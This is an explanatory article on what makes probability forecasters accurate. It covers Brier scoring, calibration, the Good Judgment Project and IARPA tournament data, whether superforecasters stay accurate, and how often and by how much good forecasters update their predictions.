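# What makes forecasters accurate, and whether teamwork improves their forecasts

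## How probability forecasts are scored, and where the data come from

In judgmental forecasting, people predict future events by weighing the evidence themselves rather than relying on a statistical model. Governments and intelligence agencies depend on it for questions with few close precedents, such as whether a ruler will lose power or a state will default on its debt. Since the 1980s, psychologists have collected many such forecasts and compared them with what happened. Researchers can use these records to study why some people forecast better than others, and whether people forecast better alone or together.

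A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to an event that will clearly either happen or not happen by a stated date. Ordinary language conveys probability poorly. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that in 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff thought a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds than that.

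A numerical forecast removes that ambiguity, but a single outcome can refute it only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it does not happen, that does not show she was wrong, because she allowed a one-in-four chance of that result. Over a hundred questions, though, about three-quarters of the events she gave 75% should happen, and a large gap would count against her. Accuracy therefore has to be judged over many forecasts, which requires a rule that turns each forecast and its outcome into a score.

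### Scoring rules

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the scoring rule that most forecasting research now uses. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted to grade forecasts of rain. The score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). If a forecaster puts 75% on an event, and so 25% on its absence, and the event occurs, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2. A forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

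Many publications count only the first of the two squares. The scale then runs from 0 to 1, the 75% forecast scores 0.0625, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Readers comparing studies need to check which version each one uses, because even specialists can mix them up. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues describe the sum of both squares but give 0.16 as the score for a 60% forecast that comes true. That is the score on the 0 to 1 scale, and the sum of both squares is 0.32.

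The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a 75% forecast for an event that occurs scores −0.29, and values closer to zero are better. The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. If a forecaster gives 1% to something that then happens, her Brier score is 1.96 on the 0 to 2 scale, barely better than the 2 she would have got for 0%. Her logarithmic score is −4.6, but at 0% it would have been minus infinity, which no later success could offset. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed the research on identifying good forecasters and found that nearly all of it used some version of the Brier score.

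Brier worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and announce something other than what they believed. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if it removes that temptation. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a forecaster's honest probability must give her the best expected score, and no other report may do as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let q be the probability she believes and p the probability she reports. On the 0 to 2 scale her expected score is

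2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, her expected Brier score is 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q), where lower is better. She can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.60 if she reports 100%. The logarithmic score, where higher is better, also rewards honest reporting because its expected value, q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), is highest when p = q.

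A scoring rule can seem fair and still reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she placed on the actual outcome. If she believes an event is 70% likely, she expects to score 0.58 by reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.70 by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery list this linear score among rules that are intuitively appealing but improper. Even a proper rule encourages honesty only in forecasters who want to maximize their expected score. A contestant who cares only about finishing first may still gamble on extreme probabilities.

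### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can earn a poor Brier score in two quite different ways, and the remedies differ too. Her percentages may not mean what they say, or she may be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The average score over many yes-or-no questions splits accordingly:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error and discrimination are both calculated from forecasts grouped by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and b, the share of all events that happened, averaged the same way. Uncertainty is b(1 − b). On the 0 to 2 scale, all three are twice as large.

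Three people forecast rain for the same 100 days, 30 of which are wet. Anna says 30% every day. Ben says 60% on 40 days, 24 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Carl divides the days into the same two groups as Ben but says 90% for the first and 0% for the second.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score (0 to 2) |
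|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Carl | 0.084 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.384 |

Anna's forecasts summarise the climate accurately but don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier made the same point with ten real forecasts from a period when it rained three times. A constant 30% would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19. Carl's problem is milder because relabelling his forecasts would fix it, which wouldn't work for Anna's. Anyone who knows his record can read his 90% as 60% and his 0% as 10%, and get Ben's score without learning anything new about the weather.

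The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. If it had rained on only five of the hundred days, a forecaster who knew just that frequency and forecast 5% every day would have scored 0.095, far better than Ben. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore a bad guide to who is the better forecaster.

### Allowing for difficulty and timing

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for questions from the same pool, but they seldom answer the same ones. In the largest such study, participants chose their own questions and attempted 121 of 199 on average, as Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. A participant could therefore get a good raw score by choosing questions with obvious answers.

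Timing also distorts the comparison. Months before an election, 50% may be the best forecast available, while in the last week the polls may justify 95%. Someone who joins in the last week and forecasts 95% scores 0.005 if the favourite wins. A forecaster who has taken part from the start will have a worse average because it includes the uncertain months, even if she judged the evidence equally well at every stage.

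The usual correction for question choice compares each forecaster with others who answered the same questions. As Atanasov and Himmelstein describe it, the method starts with a forecaster's Brier score for each day on which she has a live forecast on a question, and averages these over the days. It then subtracts the mean score of all forecasters on that question, including her, and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. Finally, it averages the results over her questions. A score of zero is average for the group, and a negative score is better than average. Suppose that on an easy question the group averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and on a hard one 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Someone who answers only the easy question and scores 0.10 has a standardised score of 0, while someone who answers only the hard one and scores 0.40 has a standardised score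 of −1. The second result is more impressive, even though the raw score is four times as high.

Scoring needs a further step when people start forecasting a question late. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, a study of a later tournament, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) carried each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it. For the days before a person's first forecast, they filled in the median score of people in the same experimental condition. They then standardised scores separately for each question and day. Other researchers use item response models from educational testing, which estimate each person's skill together with how much each question reveals about skill. One version also accounts for the time left before the question closes.

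Standardised scores from different studies should not be combined in one ranking, because a score of −0.5 among casual volunteers indicates a very different level of skill from −0.5 among proven experts. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that scores rescaled against a reference forecast are generally no longer proper, even if the underlying rule is. This was less of a problem in the tournaments, because organisers showed participants ordinary Brier scores and researchers mostly standardised them afterwards for analysis.

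### Where the data come from

The oldest of the three main bodies of evidence is psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between countries. Some questions, asked in 1988, covered events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence or whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, and sometimes chance. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) caution against treating these results as the limit of human foresight. The experts had little at stake, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity to win their wary cooperation and there was no public contest.

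The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting programme from 2011 to 2015 in which five university-based groups competed. According to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, the programme's purpose was to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely by finding better ways to elicit, weight and combine many people's judgments. Each group recruited its own forecasters and chose its own methods. IARPA supplied more than 500 questions over the four years and compared the groups by Brier score. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012, and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek debt within two months.

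The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others, won every year, and most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from its records. It recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. Mellers and colleagues report that 83% of the forecasters were men, 76% were US citizens, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Their average age was 36. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, ranging from 2 to 418. The project paid everyone who forecast on at least 25 questions $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. The only reward for accuracy was a place on the leaderboard.

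The project also randomly assigned people to training and to teams, making the tournament an experiment. At the end of each season, it moved the top 2% of its forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. Much of the published analysis covers the 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. They are a persistent and highly educated group, and results about them may not apply to people who would have dropped out. IARPA (2017) released the project's forecasts to the public, which has allowed other researchers to reanalyse them.

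IARPA's next large programme, the *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)*, combined human forecasters with statistical models. IARPA's stated reason was that people are prone to bias and can answer only a limited number of questions, while statistical models can handle many but do poorly in new or unusual situations. The published data come mainly from the programme's second trial, which ran from April to November 2019. Benjamin and colleagues, who built one of the competing systems, recruited 547 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $20 a week for at least five forecasts. A control group of 538 people used a different platform without charts or model forecasts. The 398 questions were open for between two weeks and eight months, with an average of 87 days. Nearly half concerned a series of published figures, such as one about the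 price of petrol in Nairobi in November 2019.

These were paid crowd workers, a different population from the Good Judgment volunteers, so agreement between the two tournaments is stronger evidence. Researchers still use the data. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), for example, reuses 1,055 of the forecasts, made by 111 people, to test a way of combining human and machine judgment. Both tournaments provide little evidence about distant events, because nearly all their findings on skill and teamwork come from questions that closed within weeks or months. The five-year forecasts come from a study that had no teams.

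### Three comparisons behind "teams do better"

Reports that teams forecast better than individuals can refer to three different comparisons, and a team can do better on one and worse on another. For example, if five people separately forecast an event at 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and the event happens, their scores average 0.22 on the 0 to 2 scale. If the members of a team start with the same five opinions, talk, and settle on 70% each, every member scores 0.18.

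A team member scores 0.18, better than a lone individual's 0.22, but only because the team members moved to the average of their forecasts. Nobody in the team learned anything about the event. An analyst could average the independent forecasters' numbers and get the same result, a forecast of 70% that scores 0.18. The team's advantage therefore disappears when one compares its aggregate forecast with the aggregate of equally many independent people. This comparison matters to an organisation deciding whether discussion is worth its cost, since averaging is nearly free. A team can do better than the average only if it brings out facts or arguments that separate forecasts would have missed.

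Groups being compared should have equal numbers of forecasters, because larger crowds usually give better averages. In the hybrid competition, the best official entry from Benjamin and colleagues' system scored 0.3065, better than the best official control entry's 0.3398. But the winning entry used forecasts from both groups of people, more than a thousand in all. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that their method of combining those human forecasts accounts for about 97% of the advantage, before any machine forecasts are added to the average. The gap is a fair comparison of the two systems, but it does not isolate the benefit of adding machines. A similar mismatch in numbers would spoil a test of teamwork.

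Published percentages for the Good Judgment Project also mix baselines. Tetlock and colleagues credit teams and prediction markets with roughly a 10% improvement over people working alone. They also report that the project's best aggregate beat the simple average of its untrained, independent forecasters by 60%. The 60% figure includes the effects of selection, training and statistical weighting as well as teamwork, so it cannot be used to estimate what discussion adds. The project ranked teams on its leaderboard by the median of their members' individual scores, so the rankings reflect how a typical member performed and do not measure the accuracy of a team's combined forecast.

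The remaining comparison is between the team and its best member. In the example, the person who began at 90% would have scored 0.02 alone, but the discussion worsened her score to 0.18. However, she can be identified as the best member only once the outcome is known. On any single question someone will look brilliant afterwards, often by luck, and a team can't know in advance whom to defer to. A fair test would choose the best member using earlier questions and score her on later ones. She is a serious rival to the team only if people who were accurate before tend to stay accurate.

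## Do accurate forecasters stay accurate?

Someone finishes first in every forecasting tournament, even if all the contestants are guessing. One good season is therefore weak evidence of good judgment.

If forecasting is a skill, the most accurate forecasters in one season should keep at least part of their advantage in the next, whereas if they were only lucky, they should be no better than average. Sceptics, among whom Mellers and colleagues count the essayist Nassim Taleb, think world politics is so unpredictable that accurate forecasters are just people whose preconceptions happened to match events. This view was reasonable before the tournaments, because political forecasters often wait months to learn whether they were right, the situation changes while they judge it, and they have few tested methods to use. Psychologists associate all of these conditions with poor judgment.

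The truth could lie anywhere between pure luck and pure skill, so researchers need to measure how much of a record is luck. Test designers write a person's score as

X = T + E,

where T is the person's true level and E is random error that averages zero. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from differences in T. It is 0 if the ranking is pure luck and 1 if luck plays no part. If true levels don't change and two seasons are equally reliable, the correlation between people's scores in those seasons equals the reliability.

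The same model predicts regression to the mean. A forecaster near the top of the table probably had both skill and some good luck, and the luck won't carry over. If the correlation between seasons is 0.5, forecasters who were two standard deviations better than average in the first season should average one standard deviation better in the second.

### Consistency over two seasons

Mellers and colleagues followed 743 people through the Good Judgment Project's first two seasons and found that they did better than chance. Their raw Brier scores averaged 0.30 on a scale from 0 (best) to 2, while giving every possible answer equal probability would have scored 0.53. They were on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% for chance. But these averages don't show whether some people were better forecasters than others, because a group of equally skilled forecasters could also beat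 chance, and their ranking would be luck.

The researchers tested for individual differences with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people who score well on some questions score well on others. Luck alone would give an alpha near zero, but the standardised Brier scores had an alpha of 0.88. None of the psychological tests that the same people took had an alpha above 0.71, though those tests were much shorter than the 199-question tournament. The researchers left the superforecasters out of this analysis, so their elite teams can't explain the result.

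Forecasters' early accuracy also predicted their later accuracy. The researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, of which people had attempted 15 on average. They then followed both groups over the remaining 174 questions. The best group stayed ahead for two years, by an average of 0.54 in standardised Brier score.

In that unit, 1 is the standard deviation of people's scores on a single question. Averages over many questions vary less, because good and bad luck partly cancel, and the forecasters' overall averages had a standard deviation of only 0.29. The gap is nearly twice that. If the early ranking had predicted the later one perfectly, and scores followed a normal distribution, the gap would have been about 0.93. The actual gap is a little under 60% of that, which is high for a ranking based on only 15 questions.

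This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the best forecasters. Overall averages ran from −0.57 for the most accurate person to 1.32 for the least accurate, so scores extended further at the inaccurate end. Some of the least accurate forecasters may have been careless throughout, and screening them out is easier than finding exceptional talent.

A general skill seems to account for much of the consistency. Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by format, by region and by how long they stayed open, and found that people who were accurate in one category tended to be accurate in the others. A single underlying factor explained a large share of the variance each time. That factor could partly reflect a habit of giving low probabilities. If most questions are about whether something dramatic will happen before a deadline, and it usually doesn't, someone who always gives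 low probabilities will do well in every region but worse in a more eventful year.

### Superforecasters and regression to the mean

*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project filled its elite teams. After the first season, the project ranked people within each experimental condition and invited the best. Candidates needed forecasts on at least 45 questions, and if someone declined, the next most accurate eligible person was invited. The ranking used the official tournament scores, which counted the group's average for any question a person had skipped.

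This method rewarded answering more questions as well as accuracy. Suppose two people each beat the average by 0.10 on every question they answer, but one answers 50 of 100 questions and the other answers all of them. The first person's official lead is 0.05, and the second's is 0.10.

Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean 2 years in a row". Kokotajlo (2019), however, reports "some regression to the mean" in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He says that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation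 between one year's performance and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters. He cites page 104 of *Superforecasting*, a popular book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, for both figures, but doesn't give the sample or scoring method behind either.

A year-to-year correlation of 0.65 implies substantial regression to the mean. If accuracy is normally distributed, the top 2% of forecasters average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The following year they should average about 1.6 (0.65 × 2.4), roughly the 94th percentile. They would still be excellent forecasters, but their lead over the average forecaster would have shrunk by about a third.

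The 70% figure is also hard to reconcile with that correlation. If scores in both years follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% should finish in the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. Either the rule for keeping superforecaster status was looser than finishing in the top 2%, or something besides their earlier skill helped superforecasters stay at the top.

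### What the elite teams contributed

Superforecasters worked under different conditions after they earned their rank. The project trained all of them in probabilistic reasoning and gave them exceptionally accurate teammates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, they were also more likely than people in other groups to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. Mellers told The Pennsylvania Gazette that letting them work together is "like a steroid injection". Their later scores therefore reflect training and teamwork as well as talent, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

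Horowitz and colleagues separated the two with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. A forecaster who barely qualified for an invitation and one who barely missed it had almost the same record, and a little luck could have reversed their order. If their accuracy differs sharply the next year, the invitation is the likely cause. The researchers included everyone who was invited, even those who declined. Otherwise the estimate might have reflected the greater motivation of people who accepted.

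An invitation improved the next year's standardised score by 0.265 (standard error 0.035). That is about 0.9 standard deviations, based on the spread of 0.29 between forecasters in the two-season data. The regression expected in the example above, from 2.4 to 1.6, is about 0.8, so elite placement alone could explain why superforecasters didn't regress. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different samples and the estimate applies to people near the cut-off. The estimate also reflects the combined effect of teammates, training and status, since some of the people who just missed an invitation were working alone or without training.

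Ordinary forecasters' scores may also have persisted partly because their working conditions stayed the same. In the second season, the project reassigned only people whose experimental condition it had dropped. People in ordinary teams stayed in teams, and people working alone without training usually continued to do so. Teams and training both improved accuracy, so fixed assignments made people's scores more consistent than their abilities alone would have.

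This effect is probably modest. Team membership correlated with accuracy at 0.30 and training at 0.17, so together they account for about 12% of the variance in scores (0.30² + 0.17²). Adjusting the 0.65 correlation for that entire share would still leave about 0.60.

### Doubts about superforecasters

The blogger Scott Alexander objected to treating superforecasters as a distinct category in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). About 2,800 people had signed up, and Tetlock had simply labeled the top sixty superforecasters. Any group has a top 2%, and Alexander saw no evidence of a gap between these people and those just below them. Several participants in a later thread on the LessWrong forum, *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, agreed. One compared superforecasters to professional basketball players, who are far better than most people but only slightly better than players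 in the next league down.

This is a fair criticism of the label, but it isn't evidence against persistence. A trait can be stable without a gap at the top 2%, as adult height is.

Effort is a more serious rival explanation. A contributor to the LessWrong thread who had been a superforecaster since the beginning argued that the biggest difference between top forecasters and the rest was how often they updated their forecasts. Many of the poorer performers had stopped taking part and left their old forecasts unchanged. Diligent forecasters sometimes updated after the event had already happened, a couple of days before the question closed, which improved their time-weighted scores without requiring any foresight.

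The same contributor still defended the evidence that superforecasters stay accurate, saying that mostly the same people had outperformed for several years in a row and that their rankings within the group were far more stable than chance would explain. The contributor gave no figures. On this view, an organisation can rely on someone with a good record as long as that person keeps putting in the work, but assuming they would do equally well with less time is riskier.

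Kokotajlo suspects that the year-to-year correlation understates how predictable accuracy is. The forecasters were volunteers, and some of them probably stopped following the news after having a child, falling ill or changing jobs. Full-time staff might be more consistent.

However, selecting top forecasters doesn't always produce a winning team. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* cites a tournament on CSET Foretell, a forecasting platform that an American security research centre set up. Not all of the designated top forecasters there were good, and another team had a relative Brier score four times better than theirs. A single contest between two teams is weak evidence, but how much a "top forecaster" label means does depend on the record behind it.

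### How many questions it takes to identify skill

Skill helps a forecaster on every question, while luck helps on some and hurts on others. A longer record therefore gives a clearer picture. Let r be the reliability of a score on one question. If a person answers k questions, the variance due to skill in her average score stays at r, while the variance due to luck shrinks from 1 − r to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is then

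R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which psychologists call the Spearman-Brown formula.

The Good Judgment Project's alpha of 0.88 implies an r of about 0.036 if it describes a record of all 199 questions, or about 0.057 if it describes the 121 that the average person attempted. Skill therefore explains only about 4% to 6% of the differences between people's scores on a single question.

| Questions answered | Reliability if r = 0.036 | Reliability if r = 0.057 |
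|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 27 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

A hundred answers are enough to rank forecasters fairly dependably, but seven are too few. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that tournament organisers with enough resources start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. The formula assumes that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next, so ten questions about the same war are less informative about skill than ten about different countries.

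The formula also implies that an alpha of 0.88 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79 between two halves of each forecaster's record. The reported year-to-year correlation of 0.65 is lower, perhaps because some people's skill or effort changed between seasons, or because the two figures come from different samples.

### Persistence in two smaller pools

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, looked for the same stability in IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions, and the researchers analysed forecasts from 326 volunteers who had each made at least five. The second season's pool was 547 paid workers from Mechanical Turk. In both seasons the organisers assigned people to research groups at random, so no group could attract better forecasters through its reputation.

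The researchers split each season's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared people's accuracy in the two. The correlations were 0.36 to 0.40 for the volunteers and 0.54 to 0.66 for the paid workers, depending on the measure of skill.

These correlations are lower than the Good Judgment Project's, but they come from much shorter records. The volunteers answered an average of 14 questions, or about seven in each half, and the workers answered 55, or about 27 in each half. Based on the table above, we would expect correlations of 0.21 to 0.30 for the volunteers and 0.50 to 0.62 for the workers, and the actual ones were slightly higher. The comparison is rough, because some volunteers answered far more questions than others and the scoring methods differed. Still, skill appears to have been about as stable in these pools as in the Good Judgment Project.

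Data from the paid workers also help test whether effort explains the persistence in accuracy. Their pay depended on a weekly quota, so their activity varied less than the volunteers'. If persistence came only from differences in activity, it should have been weaker in this group.

### Allowing for when people forecast

Himmelstein and colleagues compared three measures of skill. All three start by converting Brier scores to a scale that gives less weight to a few large errors. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster scores 0 for giving the correct answer a 50% probability, 1 for giving it 84%, and −1 for giving it 16%.

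The simplest measure standardises the results within each question. The second also adjusts for how long before the outcome people made their forecasts. The third is an item response model:

accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−ct) + λθ + error.

Here t is the time left until the outcome. The average accuracy on a question is b₀ long before the outcome and rises to b₁ by the time it occurs, and c determines how quickly it rises. The forecaster's skill is θ, and λ is how much skill matters on that question. If λ is close to zero, good and bad forecasters do almost equally well, so their answers are of little use for identifying who is skilled.

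Adjusting for timing did not weaken the correlation between the two halves. This helps answer the complaint about late updates, because the correlation should have weakened if better timing were the main source of consistency. For the paid workers, the correlation rose from 0.54 with the simple measure to 0.60 with the time adjustment and 0.66 with the item response model. For the volunteers, the figures were 0.36, 0.40 and 0.36.

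### When a track record becomes more useful than a test

A new forecaster has no record, so organisers must initially rely on tests of ability, thinking style and knowledge. Himmelstein and colleagues studied how soon a forecaster's record predicts accuracy better than these tests do. They used volunteers' results on the first 10 questions to resolve, then the first 20, and so on up to 80, to predict accuracy on questions 81 to 188. Their models also included test scores, age, gender and education.

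Past performance became the stronger predictor once 20 questions had resolved. In the second season, the researchers first measured this at 20 questions, and past performance was already the stronger predictor. By then the paid workers had made an average of only nine forecasts each.

"Past performance" in this analysis includes how active people were. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did. Many of these were repeat forecasts on the same questions, so the count partly measured how often people updated. Among the paid workers, past accuracy was the most predictive performance measure from the start.

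With results from 80 questions, the full model explained 57% of the lasting differences in accuracy between volunteers with item response estimates, and 34% with the simple measure. The advantage of the item response estimates could partly come from fitting a complicated model closely to one set of data, so the researchers held back the last questions in each season and tested their predictions on those.

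| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with later accuracy, volunteers | Correlation with later accuracy, paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores alone | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance, simple measure | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past performance, adjusted for timing | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Past performance, item response model | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Adjusting for timing helped in both pools. The item response model had no reliable advantage over the simpler time adjustment, which takes a computer seconds to calculate rather than an hour or more. Adding test scores to either adjusted measure did not improve the predictions. All the questions were about geopolitics, and many covered topics the forecasters didn't know well. Himmelstein and colleagues caution that the results may differ in fields where people have more expertise.

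Giving more weight to people with better item response estimates of skill also made aggregate forecasts more accurate than weighting everyone equally. On the volunteers' last 64 questions, it reduced the Brier score from 0.271 to 0.238 on the 0 to 2 scale, an improvement of about 12%. On the paid workers' last 98 questions, it reduced the score from 0.339 to 0.324, or about 4%.

Weighting forecasts by test scores alone gave 0.239 for the volunteers and 0.331 for the paid workers. The volunteers took these tests before making any forecasts, yet weighting by test scores improved their aggregate forecast almost as much as weighting by track record.

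## What accurate forecasters have in common

An organisation can test new forecasters before they have a track record, and it can watch how they work long before their first questions resolve. Mellers and colleagues studied both kinds of evidence in the Good Judgment Project's first two seasons, correlating each measure with the standardised Brier scores of the 743 regular participants. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people who scored higher on the measure forecast more accurately.

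| Measure | What it records | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | Ability to complete visual patterns | −0.23 |
| Cognitive reflection | Ability to resist tempting wrong answers | −0.15 |
| Political knowledge | Scores on two true-or-false quizzes | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Self-reported willingness to consider contrary evidence | −0.10 |
| Deliberation time | Time spent viewing a question before forecasting | −0.30 |
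| Updating frequency | Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |

### Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness

In the matrix test, people see a pattern of shapes with one missing and choose the shape that completes it. The test requires no language or general knowledge, so psychologists often use it to measure intelligence. In one cognitive reflection question, people are told that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and they judge whether it follows that roses are flowers. It doesn't, because things other than flowers could have petals too. The political quizzes covered current affairs, such as whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute.

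Actively open-minded thinking means weighing evidence fairly even when it contradicts one's own view. The researchers measured it by asking forecasters how much they agreed with seven statements, so the score depends on how people see themselves. The average score was 5.91 out of 7, too close to the maximum to distinguish the forecasters well.

These relationships are all weak. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the differences in accuracy (0.23²), so many people who did well on the matrix test must have forecast badly. Intelligence also mattered less as the tournament went on. The matrix test's correlation with accuracy weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have helped people with lower scores catch up, or the later questions may have depended less on reasoning ability.

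The sample probably makes intelligence look less important than it is. The forecasters averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the matrix test, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. They averaged 2.10 on the original three cognitive reflection questions, close to the 2.18 averaged by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kokotajlo notes that when nearly everyone in a group is able, differences in ability can't explain much of the variation in their results. If the forecasters' matrix scores varied only two-thirds as much as the general public's, the standard statistical correction would raise the correlation from 0.23 to about 0.33. The participants were also mostly male volunteers, so the tests might predict accuracy better or worse in other groups.

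Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence also consistently predicted accuracy in IARPA's later tournament. Scores on a test of completing number series correlated with error at −0.15 among the volunteers and −0.30 among the paid workers. Open-mindedness predicted accuracy less consistently, with correlations of −0.15 among the volunteers and zero among the paid workers.

Mellers and colleagues also calculated multiple correlations, which show how closely the best weighted combination of several measures tracks accuracy. The correlation was 0.31 for intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness, 0.34 for working conditions (training and team membership), and 0.54 for deliberation and updating. For all of these combined, it was 0.64, which accounts for about 41% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. They fitted the weights to the same data they were explaining, and acknowledge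 that the correlations would be lower on new data.

### Why frequent updating predicts accuracy

Updating frequency had the highest correlation in the table, partly because later forecasts are easier. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50% on an event that eventually happens. One never returns to the question, while the other follows the news and moves to 80% for the middle third of the period and 95% for the last third. On the 0 to 2 scale, the first forecaster scores 0.5 and the second averages 0.195, although they judged the original evidence equally well.

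Mellers and colleagues checked for this by scoring only each person's first forecast on a question. The effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. Frequent updating therefore doesn't show that someone can predict further ahead. It is still valuable to an organisation that wants current forecasts, because people who return to a question give better information by the end.

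The project measured deliberation time only as how long people viewed a question on its website, so its figures leave out preparation done elsewhere. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that he spent perhaps fifteen minutes a day making predictions but several hours reading news and listening to relevant podcasts.

Tetlock makes a stronger claim about effort in *Superforecasting*. He says the best predictor of becoming a superforecaster is "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, and that it is roughly three times as powerful as intelligence, the next best predictor. Kokotajlo found no data behind this claim and no explanation of how anyone had measured the trait. The published results on updating support a more limited claim, since the correlation for updating is about twice that for matrix reasoning and largely reflects later forecasts.

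### Small updates and good first forecasts

How much forecasters change their minds is as informative about their accuracy as how often they do. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who worked alone during the project's four seasons. A forecaster who starts at 25%, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has made updates of 20 and 36 percentage points, an average of 28. The average participant made two forecasts per question, including the first, and changed the forecast by 20 points when updating.

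The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves and measured updating habits in one and accuracy in the other, so that luck on a particular question couldn't produce the result. The more accurate forecasters updated more often and in smaller steps. Updating frequency correlated at −0.32 with Brier scores, which are lower for more accurate forecasts, and update size correlated at 0.45. For an untrained forecaster with average habits, including updates of 20 points, a statistical model predicted a Brier score of 0.36 on the 0 to 2 scale. The predicted score was 0.33 with updates of 10 points and 0.39 with updates of 31 points.

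People who made small updates were already more accurate on their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. We therefore can't conclude from their accuracy that forecasters should make smaller changes. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than other people's, but their last forecasts were much better.

Atanasov and colleagues then recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each update had been larger or smaller. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger would have improved scores by only about 0.3%, so forecasters on average were updating by about the right amount. If someone starts at 90% when the right probability is 20%, moving in small steps would only keep them wrong for longer.

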